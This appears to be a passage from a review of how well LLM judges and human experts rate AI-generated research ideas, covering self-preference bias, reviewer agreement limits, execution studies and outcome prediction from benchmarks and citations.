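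The experts complained that the generated questions were narrow, but the models had been told to be specific and not to bring in themes from outside the papers they were given. Sinhahajari and colleagues removed those instructions and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write new questions. Experts found these broader, but in a new set of 50 pairs both LLM judges still usually rated the reference as less tied to its source paper (35 to 4 for Gemini and 31 to 5 for DeepSeek). Experts also still considered the references less obvious, by 31 to 12 and 28 to 18, perhaps partly because the new questions were still narrower. Gemini preferred the new questions by 25 to 11 and DeepSeek by 20 to 19. If each new question was again the best of five, it would win 5/6 of the time at equal quality, and both results are below that.

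Sinhahajari and colleagues suggest adding narrowness as a separate criterion, because LLM judges' verdicts on it agreed with experts' verdicts on non-obviousness. Agreement with Expert 1 was 72% and 76%, but chance alone would have given 66% and 71%, because the judges and the expert both mostly chose the reference. Agreement with Expert 2 was slightly below chance. Narrowness may be worth scoring, but these figures don't show that it identifies the questions experts find obvious.

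### The same projects in human and machine words

A second study with human reviewers, *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, held the research idea constant. Experts supplied a title, background and goal for eight projects. For each project, a researcher and three AI assistants then wrote separate one-page plans, for a total of 32 proposals. ChatGPT corrected the grammar in the researchers' plans, with instructions to change as little as possible.

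Four human reviewers and two AI reviewers scored the anonymous proposals from 1 to 5 on clarity, methods, resources and feasibility. The table gives the averages across these four qualities.

| Author of the proposal | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |
| Researcher | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |

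The human reviewers gave AI proposals an average of 3.51 and researchers' proposals 3.52. Claude gave AI proposals 4.47 and researchers' proposals 3.59, and ChatGPT gave them 4.41 and 3.47. The AI reviewers scored researchers' proposals about the same as the human reviewers did, but scored AI proposals almost a point higher.

A preference for proposals from the reviewer's own model family explains almost none of this. Claude scored Claude's proposals 0.38 points below ChatGPT's, while ChatGPT scored them 0.50 points below. The 0.12-point difference is consistent with family preference, but eight projects are far too few to distinguish it from chance. Both reviewers also rated DeepSeek's proposals far above the researchers', although neither shares a developer with DeepSeek.

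The AI reviewers correctly identified the source of all 32 proposals. They said the AI proposals had features such as uniform five-phase plans, long lists of tools and standard paragraphs about risk, while the researchers' had specific citations and more unusual jargon. Human reviewers recognised 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the researchers'. When a version of ChatGPT scored all the proposals before considering who wrote them, it still favoured the AI proposals by 1.01 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, recognised only 67% of the AI proposals but still favoured them as a group by 0.52 points. This suggests that a judge can favour AI proposals without identifying all of them.

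This is good evidence of a general preference for machine style, but the AI reviewers may also have applied the scoring guide more literally. The guide reserved top marks for plans that specified their tools precisely and addressed risks, and AI assistants rarely omit these details. The gap was 1.1 to 1.2 points for clarity and resources, but only about 0.6 to 0.8 for methods and feasibility, where a tidy plan helps less. Whether a complete but generic list of tools deserves a 5 depends partly on what the guide was meant to reward.

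The human scores are also an imperfect standard. The four human reviewers had co-written the study, and they often disagreed. They preferred the researcher's proposal in five of the eight projects, while the AI reviewers preferred the AI proposal in all eight. The human reviewers' average scores for the AI and human proposals were equal partly because one thin human plan scored only 2.4.

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human proposal's score and the AI advantage on the same project. The correlation is partly automatic, because they calculate the advantage by subtracting that human score. Since the ideas came from experts and stayed fixed, the study can't show whether AI reviewers overrate the novelty of machine-generated ideas.

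### GPT-4o as contestant and judge

In IdeaBench, GPT-4o ranked its own ideas against target ideas that it had rewritten. Self-preference could have helped it reach its novelty score of 0.766, but a preference for its own wording would largely cancel out, because both its ideas and the target were in its words. When GPT-4o ranked Llama's ideas against the target, that preference would have helped the target.

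The largest Llama model scored 0.677 with all the references. With only five, it scored 0.647, above GPT-4o's 0.614. Self-preference cannot explain why GPT-4o ranked another developer's ideas above targets written in its own words. A preference for its own model family doesn't explain the scores either, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, also from OpenAI, had the lowest novelty score in the main test. A general preference for machine-generated content, such as links between separate lines of research, could have raised several models' scores at once, but so could real novelty.

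Self-preference could still have affected the order of the models. If GPT-4o had favoured its own ideas by 8.4 points, the largest family effect that Awuni and colleagues found, its corrected score would be 0.682, almost level with Llama's. This is only an illustration, because the judges in Awuni and colleagues' study were different models comparing chatbot answers. Guo and colleagues could have applied the formula directly if they had had Llama and Gemini rank the same lists.

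The low feasibility scores are harder to attribute to wording, because GPT-4o's ideas scored only 0.166 against the rewritten targets even though GPT-4o had written both.

### Remedies

Evaluators should at least use a judge from a different developer, which removes self-preference and most family preference. This would not have helped in the Kavli IPMU study, where both companies' models favoured all three AI authors. Evaluators should also remove labels and phrases that identify the source, including "your own".

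Panels reduce the errors of individual judges, but the choice of members matters. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel drawn from four model families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates, and the outcome differed in 18.5% of comparisons. Even a balanced panel is unfair to people, because each AI contestant has a related judge and the human ideas have none. With one related judge in four and the average family effect of 6.7 points, the generated ideas would gain about 1.7 points. Leaving out the related judge for each comparison would remove this advantage, but neither that nor a larger panel would remove a preference that all the judges share.

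Rewriting every idea in one format addresses style more directly. In chatbot experiments by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both sides' answers in the same lively style. The measured self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B then fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of the 70B version from 3.3 to 1.4. The rewriting has to cover both sides, which it did not in IdeaBench, and the judge should not be the model that did the rewriting. Somebody should also check that the rewriting has not removed the detail that made an idea good.

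Rewriting leaves the content unchanged, however, and prompt wording still affected verdicts after Sternlicht and colleagues had put all their ideas in one format.

Judging each quality separately may help a little. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer on each of five qualities and took the majority verdict, which reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased models. Much of that average came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. The average reduction for the other three was below 20%.

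None of these remedies reveals a preference that every available model shares. To detect one, evaluators need people to judge at least a sample of the same ideas. The sample can be small if the bias is large. The Kavli IPMU team found a gap of almost a full point with four reviewers and 32 one-page proposals.

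## How far rankings agree with experts

Human judgment can reveal a preference that all LLM judges share, but experts disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier scores. When an LLM judge and an expert differ, the LLM may be wrong, or the expert's score may partly reflect chance. Any comparison therefore has to start by measuring how often two experts agree on the same ideas.

### The first large blind study

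Si and colleagues ran the first large comparison of human and AI ideas in 2024. Their 49 writers, mostly doctoral students, spent an average of 5.5 hours on each idea. Their 79 reviewers spent about half an hour on each review. Of these reviewers, 72 had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals before, and 24 had also written an idea for the study. Every idea received two to four reviews. Nobody reviewed their own idea or one from their own institution, and every reviewer saw at least one human and one AI idea.

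Si and colleagues matched the topics and edited all the proposals into one style, then asked experts to tell the AI proposals from the human ones. The experts were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. However, the AI proposals were longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the human ones, which may have made them look more thorough.

The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 10. The agent's LLM ranker selected one group of AI ideas, and the first author selected the other by hand.

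| Quality | Human ideas | AI ideas, LLM selection | AI ideas, human selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Reviews that share an idea or a reviewer are not independent, so Si and colleagues ran three tests, with a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study makes several comparisons. The first test treated each review as a data point, the second used each idea's average score, and the third used the average difference between each reviewer's scores for AI and human ideas. Both groups of AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on novelty in all three tests. In the third test, reviewers gave the LLM-selected ideas 0.94 points more for novelty than the human ideas.

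None of the tests found a significant difference in feasibility, but the study was too small to rule one out. For the LLM-selected ideas, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 points below the human ideas to 0.2 above. Feasibility was barely correlated with the overall score (0.10, compared with 0.73 for novelty and 0.85 for excitement), so a judge trained to predict overall scores would learn very little about feasibility.

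The human writers submitted ordinary ideas rather than their best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their submission in the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI ideas therefore seemed more novel than a competent researcher's ordinary ideas, which is a weaker result than seeming more novel than published ones.

### How often the reviewers agreed

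To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half agreed on which of those ideas were high and which were low. For the LLM judges, they used all the reviews to pick the top and bottom quarters, then checked whether each judge scored the top ideas above its own median and the bottom ideas below it.

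| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| Reviewers with other reviewers | 56.1% |
| Claude 3.5, pairwise tournament | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.5, direct scores | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o, direct scores | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, pairwise tournament | 45.0% |
| AI Scientist reviewer | 43.3% |

Agreement between reviewers on the same measure was 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for the ICLR 2024 papers on language models.

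The differences between the LLM judges mean little. All five results are whole multiples of one-sixtieth, so the test probably contained only 60 ideas. The best judge would then have been right on 32 of them, and the confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 41% to 66%. Si and colleagues are right that none of these judges had been shown to be reliable, but the test could not show that the best one was worse than the reviewers.

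The spread of the scores also suggests the reviewers agreed very little. Overall scores in single reviews of the human ideas had a standard deviation of 1.90. If the reviewers had scored without regard to the idea, the averages of each idea's two to four reviews would have had a standard deviation of about 1.22. The actual standard deviation of these averages was 1.16. For the LLM-selected ideas, it was 1.34, slightly more than the 1.14 expected by chance.

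The Claude ranker scored 53.3% on the study's ideas, far below the 71.4% of ICLR pairs in which it had picked the accepted paper. One reason is that the reviewers' judgments used to score it were less reliable, since human reviewers also agreed with each other much less about ideas than about finished papers. Another is that the ICLR proposals were rewritten from finished projects and may have kept some of what made those papers succeed, while the study's ideas had not yet produced results.

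The study's ideas were probably also closer to each other in quality than accepted and rejected papers are. The ranker had already selected one group of AI ideas as winners of its own tournament, so it had little ability left to tell them apart. A judge's accuracy on conference papers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a shortlist of untested ideas.

### The same researcher, a few weeks later

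Experts sometimes disagree with their own earlier ratings. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one human idea, the control, from a recent paper in the researcher's field. The researchers did not know in advance that the control would be the same in both rounds. They rated each idea on nine scales, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

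The two overall scores for the control had an intraclass correlation of 0.586, where 1 would mean identical scores. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.35 to 0.76. Ratings of originality were about as consistent as the overall score, while ratings of clarity were much less consistent. On the overall scale of 0 to 10, one researcher's score had to change by more than 4.4 points to count confidently as a real change of opinion.

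The control's score rose by 0.44 points on average, but the confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise may be due to chance. The study gives stronger evidence that researchers are inconsistent than that their standards drift in one direction. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant change in how much each quality counted towards the overall score.

Between the rounds, they adjusted an LLM judge to match the first set of ratings and used it to select the AI ideas for the second round. The average rating of the AI ideas rose by 0.29 points, which would have looked like an improvement without the control, an unchanged idea whose rating rose just as much. After they subtracted each researcher's change on the control, the difference was −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. This doesn't show that the adjustment was useless, because the interval is wide and almost half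 the ideas were the same in both rounds.

In both rounds, the control ideas scored substantially higher than the AI ideas. The control ideas came from published papers, unlike the human ideas in the study by Si and colleagues.

### The limit on agreement

Even a perfect judge cannot agree completely with an inconsistent expert. Suppose each expert's score is the field's shared opinion plus a random error, and the scores of two experts have a correlation of *r*. A judge that knew the shared opinion exactly would have a correlation of √*r* with one expert. With the average of *k* experts, its correlation would be

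√(*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

Averaging raises the limit because the experts' random errors partly cancel out. It also raises another expert's correlation with the average, to *r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), but this stays below the limit because that expert makes errors too.

In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 proposals from nine AI systems, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56. This is a realistic value for *r*, and the table shows what follows from it.

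| Experts in the average | Correlation of a perfect judge | Correlation of one more expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

The three best LLM judges in *IdeaScientist* agreed with the experts slightly less than another expert would. Their correlations with the average of the two experts were 0.51 to 0.59, while a third expert should reach about 0.63. The study describes the judges' results as comparable to the agreement between the experts, but that figure, 0.56, is the correlation between two single experts, not between one expert and an average. The judges were also well short of the highest correlation possible given how much the experts disagreed.

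A similar calculation works for choices between two ideas. If each expert picks the field's preferred idea with probability *p*, two experts agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Artiles and colleagues had experts compare pairs of AI-generated research reports, and two experts agreed 58% of the time. This implies that *p* is 70%, so a perfect judge would agree with a single expert 70% of the time and with the majority of five experts 84% of the time. Their LLM judge agreed with single experts 68% of the time and with the majority on 8 out of 10 pairs. Both results are close to these limits, but the interval for the first runs from 54% to 80%, and the second comes from only ten pairs.

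A judge can therefore agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other and still be far from perfect. The calculation also assumes that experts' errors are independent. If experts share a mistake, averaging the judgments of more experts will not remove it.

### Scientists rating ideas from their own papers

The largest set of expert ratings comes from *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences to rate AI hypotheses on puzzles from their own papers. Of the 6,749 who took part, 5,259 provided the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. In each set, a scientist scored one hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to pursue it. The scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses, which may have affected their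 scores.

Three LLM judges scored the hypotheses on the same scales as the scientists, and none had a correlation above 0.35 with them on any quality. Only one scientist rated each hypothesis, so disagreement between scientists limits how high the correlation could be. If two equally qualified scientists had a correlation of 0.3, even a perfect judge would reach only 0.55. Still, the judges had the obvious weakness of scoring almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores made little difference.

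Bao and colleagues also turned the ratings into 5,000 pairs of hypotheses to test how often different methods predicted a scientist's preference. Measures based on shared phrases, distance in meaning or likelihood were close to chance on novelty. The table shows results for the LLM judges and for a model that Bao and colleagues trained on the preferences of other scientists in the same field.

| Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
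|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, separate scores | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| DeepSeek R1, separate scores | 41% | 40% | 48% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, separate scores | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct choice | 53% | 58% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1, direct choice | 55% | 56% | 60% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, direct choice | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Trained model, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained model, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

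The results below 50% probably don't mean that the judges preferred the hypotheses that scientists ranked lower. A judge that gives both hypotheses the same score has not picked the right one, and these judges often gave nearly identical scores. The pairs were also hard to judge, because the two hypotheses in each pair were next to each other in a scientist's ranking of five.

Training clearly helped. In biology, the trained model beat the best existing reward model, which learns to predict human preferences, by an average of 14 percentage points. The fairest comparison is with o4-mini Deep Research choosing directly, which the trained model beat by only about 6 points. This comparison is rough because the o4-mini figures cover all fields.

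Bao and colleagues emphasise that their trained models agree with experts more often than human reviewers agree with each other, a rate they put at 61.0%. That figure comes from reviews of conference papers, since no second scientist rated these hypotheses. If it applied here, a perfect judge would agree with the scientist about 73% of the time, so the models would still have room to improve.

The scientists' ratings also depended on how closely a hypothesis resembled their own. For every 0.1 increase in cosine similarity, ratings rose by about 0.34 points for probability and 0.23 for feasibility but fell by 0.32 for novelty. Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses similar to their own, even after Bao and colleagues accounted for all three ratings.

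The scientists may have favored hypotheses close to their own work because those ideas were familiar, but they also knew how their own studies had turned out. A hypothesis close to one they had tested and confirmed is more likely to be true. This knowledge doesn't as easily explain why they were more willing to pursue such hypotheses, because the statistical model already included probability. A judge trained on these preferences could therefore learn to recommend what researchers are already doing.

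### Similar reasons, different scores

Random disagreement should matter less if an evaluation keeps only the ideas on which experts agree. Schopf and Färber (2026) did this in *Is this Idea Novel?* for RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. They removed every paper whose reviewers' novelty scores differed by more than one point, then averaged the remaining scores and converted them to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). An LLM summarised each paper's idea and combined the reviewers' comments into one explanation of the score. The judges received the idea and about 25 abstracts of related work, and had to give a score and reasons.

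The judges gave similar reasons to the reviewers. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. Very few of its claims lacked support in the material it was given. However, the coverage measure doesn't penalise extra arguments, and GPT-5 made about as many additional points as the reviewers made in total. The benchmark also excluded reviewers' explanations that the idea and the abstracts could not support, leaving those a model was most likely to find.

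The scores were much worse. GPT-5 had the highest macro-F1 across the five levels of novelty, at 17.2%. Picking a level at random would score about 18.5%, given the number of test ideas at each level. The judges mostly gave scores of 3 or 4, and none of the seven correctly identified any idea as "not novel".

The models' errors were usually small, averaging about one point. Schopf and Färber take this as a sign that the models' judgments of novelty are imprecise but not fundamentally different from reviewers'. But a judge that answered 3 every time would have an average error of 0.86, lower than the best models' 0.93.

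Reviewer disagreement is a weak explanation for these results, because the benchmark had removed most of it. A better explanation is that the reviewers had used a different scale and nobody told the judges how the conversion worked, so a judge could rank the ideas quite well and still give the wrong numbers. The reviewers also scored full papers, including the novelty of the experimental findings, whereas the judges saw only a summary of the problem, aim and method. A correlation would have been more informative about ranking than exact matches.

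### Human noise or a shared direction

The best judges in *IdeaScientist* were almost as reliable as another expert on 50 proposals. The test in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* is less informative because it covered only 20 ideas. The judge's quality scores had a correlation of 0.307 with the average scores of three doctoral students, and the confidence interval was about −0.16 to 0.66.

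Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, tested an LLM judge on 98 of the human and AI ideas from the 2024 blind study. The judge searched the literature before scoring novelty, and its scores correlated at 0.41 with the reviewers' averages. Its scores differed from individual reviewers' scores by 1.70 points on average, while reviewers differed from each other by 1.73. Shen and colleagues conclude that the judge disagrees with experts no more than experts disagree with each other.

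The 1.70-point difference is weak support for this, because a judge that gave every idea a 5 would differ from single reviewers by only about 1.5 points if the scores roughly followed a bell curve. The correlation is better evidence, but part of it may come from the judge recognising machine-written ideas. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel on average, so a judge that gave every AI idea one score and every human idea a lower one would correlate with their scores at about 0.28 without assessing any idea.

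Si and colleagues warned in 2024 that an LLM judge may be more consistent than a person but rely on misleading features, which they describe as "trading variance for bias". Later studies have found signs of this. When Ma and colleagues compared proposals, two LLM judges gave the same verdict 82% of the time and two researchers 44%, although much of that gap comes from ties. In a study by Sinhahajari and colleagues, experts usually preferred the reference questions, while the LLM judges preferred the generated ones.

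Bao and colleagues also had two LLM judges rate the scientists' own hypotheses. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 and the scientists' hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists rated only the AI hypotheses, so we don't know whether they would also have found those more novel than their own.

A judge can be about as noisy as human experts and still be biased. Suppose it ranked AI ideas exactly as experts do but added one point to each idea's score. Its rankings of AI ideas would correlate perfectly with the experts', yet it would prefer the AI idea whenever an AI idea and a human idea were equally good. The tests in *IdeaScientist* and *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* used only AI-generated ideas, so they could not have detected this bias.

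An evaluator comparing human and AI ideas should report the judge's agreement with experts separately for each group, along with the average gap that the judge and the experts each find between the groups. Experts can estimate that gap even when they disagree about individual ideas, because random errors cancel out over many reviews. Reviewers in the 2024 study agreed with each other only 56.1% of the time, but more than 100 reviews per group were enough to establish a difference of about 0.8 points in perceived novelty.

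## How far rankings predict what happens when ideas are tried

An expert's score for an untested idea is partly a prediction, and the only way to check it is to try the idea. Few evaluations do this, so most judgments of feasibility are based on a short text.

### Feasibility from a paragraph

A judge can check novelty against the literature, but feasibility depends on facts that a short proposal usually leaves out, such as how many patients a clinic can recruit. In *HypER* (2025), experts and an LLM judge rated the same 15 hypotheses. The correlation between the experts' rankings and the LLM's was 0.57 for clarity, 0.51 for impact and −0.08 for feasibility, though 15 hypotheses are too few to establish the difference. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 generated ideas on six qualities. Soundness, which is closely related to feasibility, was the hardest to agree on for both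 the experts and the LLM judges. On every other quality, GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts as closely as they agreed with each other.

### The published idea's head start

The low feasibility scores in IdeaBench don't show that the generated ideas were impractical. The ideas could all be feasible and still be less certain to work than a published idea, which somebody has already carried out.

An idea taken from a published paper also already includes corrections made during the research. In the execution study, Si and colleagues counted an average of 2.9 changes to each human idea and 3.1 to each AI idea between the proposal and the finished project, mostly to datasets, sample sizes and other experimental details.

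Deleting the results from a paper does not undo the corrections researchers made to their plans during the work. For *ScholarEval*, Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) wanted research ideas as they stood before the work began, but found too few sources. They instead extracted 117 ideas from the first submitted versions of papers, dropped the results sections, and had experts check that each idea was faithful to the planning stage. This was more careful than the rewriting in IdeaBench, which left some results in. But the researchers who wrote the source papers had still written their methods sections after learning which methods worked. Plans that researchers register before collecting data would be a fairer source of human ideas.

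### Carrying out 43 ideas

The execution study avoids this head start because its human and AI ideas all began as untested proposals from the 2024 blind study. Si and colleagues let each of the 43 researchers choose a topic, then randomly assigned each of them an idea, 19 from humans and 24 from AI. The researchers could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method. Each wrote a paper of at least four pages. Then 58 reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

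The table gives average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, for the same ideas before and after execution. The effectiveness score refers to expected effectiveness before execution and measured effectiveness after it.

| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
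| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four qualities before execution and lower on all four afterwards. This reversal is uncertain, because none of the differences after execution is statistically significant when each idea counts once. When every review counts separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty, but reviews of the same project are not independent. The evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more is stronger, since the two groups' drops differed significantly on all four qualities. Poorer execution doesn't seem to explain the larger drop. Reviewers gave the two groups almost identical marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, although researchers spent fewer hours on the AI ideas (94 on average, compared with 113 for the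 human ideas).

Chance may have exaggerated the drop in effectiveness. AI ideas led human ideas on expected effectiveness by about 0.4 points in the full 2024 study, but by 1.17 points among the 43 ideas that researchers carried out. If the extra 0.8 points came from generous reviews of some AI ideas and harsh reviews of some human ones, they would have disappeared with any new set of reviewers. That would explain more than two-fifths of the 1.83 points by which AI ideas dropped more than human ideas. Chance doesn't explain the drop in novelty in the same way, because the AI ideas' lead among the 43 was about the same as in the full study, and they still lost a point.

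The reviewers' comments suggest another reason for the drop. Before the ideas were tried, reviewers often scored them assuming the experiments would succeed. Afterwards they could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that hardly anyone had mentioned when reading the proposals.

Nobody scored feasibility after execution, but the changes made to the ideas give some indication of it. Six AI ideas included evaluations by people, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. No human idea needed this change. A reviewer of one of the six proposals had praised its plan to recruit native speakers and cultural experts, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticised the lack of human evaluation. When Si and colleagues left out the six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. Another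 AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist. The researchers also stopped one project because its idea was too vague to carry out, so the scores exclude the clearest failure of feasibility.

Within each group, scores given before execution also predicted poorly which ideas would do well. Across the four qualities, the correlation between scores before and after execution ranged from −0.32 to 0.17 for AI ideas and from −0.08 to 0.21 for human ideas. With 24 ideas, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the reviewers may have had some foresight that the study was too small to detect. But an LLM judge that perfectly reproduced the reviewers' original scores would have predicted the outcomes no better than the reviewers did.

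### Predicting which method works better

Many AI papers compare several methods on the same tests, so researchers can get outcomes from them without running new experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used such papers to build pairs of competing methods, for example two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules. Each pair came from a comparison within one paper, so differences in set-up between papers could not decide the result. The method that won on more benchmarks, out of at least three, counted as the better one. A language model summarised each method and was told to leave out the results.

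Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 of these pairs and combined it with a program that searches for and summarises earlier papers. They tested the system on 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one method published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended. The system picked the better method in 77.0% of pairs. GPT-4.1 without the extra training scored 51.9%, and other off-the-shelf models scored similarly, even with the same search program.

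Wen and colleagues are too harsh in describing the off-the-shelf models as no better than random guessing. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and an answer counted as correct only if the model was right both times. A model that guessed each time would therefore score 25%. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) acknowledge this in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, where their own test uses the same rule. If GPT-4.1 contradicted itself on 30% of pairs, for example, it was right on 74% of the others.

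Human experts also found it hard to predict the winners from summaries. Wen and colleagues had 25 researchers judge 45 pairs in their own areas of language processing, with five experts per pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). The experts answered once per pair, so guessing would have given them 50%, and they showed no sign of doing better than that. The seven-pair difference between the experts and the system could easily be due to chance.

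A model could do well on such a test by learning that the newest method in a paper usually wins. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about as accurate when the newer method lost as when it won. They also checked 289 other features, such as how specialised a method was. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when a feature favoured the winner and 68.5% when it favoured the loser. The system may therefore have relied on some of these features, but they cannot explain most of its success.

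The most relevant test for judging new ideas used unpublished projects from the execution study. The system predicted whether each idea would beat the existing method that the researchers had compared it with. It was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 78%). This result is encouraging, but the sample is far too small to show that the 77% accuracy holds for new ideas.

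Mule and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on pairs of methods from public language-processing leaderboards. It scored 77.1% on new pairs from the same field, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The second test was probably harder because it did not require a minimum gap between the two methods' results, but the small model also lost its whole advantage over GPT-5. A laboratory should therefore test such a predictor on its own kind of research.

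Predictions are even weaker in the natural sciences. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of experiments with 14% to 26% accuracy, and human experts with about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were, so their confidence could not be used to decide which experiments to skip.

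### Citations as the outcome

Citation counts exist for far more papers than experimental comparisons do. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciJudgeBench, a set of 720,341 pairs of papers drawn from 2.1 million papers. The papers in each pair are matched by field and date, but one has far more citations. The judge reads both titles and abstracts and predicts which paper has more citations.

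Training on these pairs raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, about level with GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were later than any in its training pairs. It also improved on pairs in which both papers were linked to the same faculty member, so it had not just learned which researchers are famous.

These abstracts describe finished work, often including the results. A judge can therefore learn which results attract citations without learning which untested ideas are promising. Tong and colleagues also used a trained judge to train a model to propose ideas. Three LLMs preferred the model's new proposals to those it made before this training in 81.5% of cases, but nobody carried out the ideas.

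*From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) used citations to compare ways of judging papers. GPT-4o mini compared random pairs from 7,158 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, and a Bradley–Terry model turned its choices into a ranking. The top-ranked papers, equal in number to those the conference accepted, averaged 20.0 citations, compared with 19.4 for the accepted papers, 11.4 for papers chosen by having an LLM score each one separately, and 8.6 for a random selection. Most of the separate scores were 6 or 7, so they hardly distinguished the papers. This is good evidence for comparing finished papers in pairs.

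The pairwise ranking also changed which kinds of work were selected. Its top papers were closer in topic to other submissions than the conference's top papers were, and the difference was significant at three of the five conferences tested. At ICLR 2023, ten institutions produced 43.8% of the ranking's top papers, compared with 27.0% of the conference's. The ranking accepted 12% of the ICLR 2024 papers on learning theory, while human reviewers accepted 50%. A judge can therefore match experts on average citations while narrowing the range of research accepted.

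Citations measure attention from other researchers. They don't show whether a result is true or whether the work was worth the resources it used, and a good paper in a small field may have few readers. Zhang and colleagues also point out a circularity, since acceptance at a conference makes a paper more visible and so brings it more citations. An important paper may also go unrecognized for years.

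A generated idea has no citations of its own, so *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) scored ideas by the citations and publication venues of similar later papers. Llama 3.3 generated 200 ideas, half of them with the help of a search limited to papers from before June 2023. A program then matched each idea with similar papers from the next 30 months. Each matching paper's score was 0.6 times its citations (scaled from 0 to 1), plus 0.4 if it appeared at a top conference. An idea received the score of its highest-scoring match, or zero if it had no matches.

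The median score for ideas generated with the search was 0.403. Nearly all of that must come from the 0.4 for a top conference, so the measure depends much more on where a matching paper appeared than on how often researchers cited it. The model's training data ran to December 2023. Jiang treats the six months after the cutoff as a safety margin, but the model may already have seen papers from those months that it was supposed to anticipate. One of the successful ideas matched IP-Adapter, a paper from August 2023.

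Among the ideas generated with the search, scores correlated negatively with an LLM judge's novelty ratings (−0.29) and positively with its feasibility ratings (0.25). Neither correlation was significant among the other 100 ideas. Jiang takes the negative correlation as a sign that LLMs overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. But even an accurate judge of novelty could produce it, because a truly unusual idea is less likely to resemble a paper published soon afterwards.

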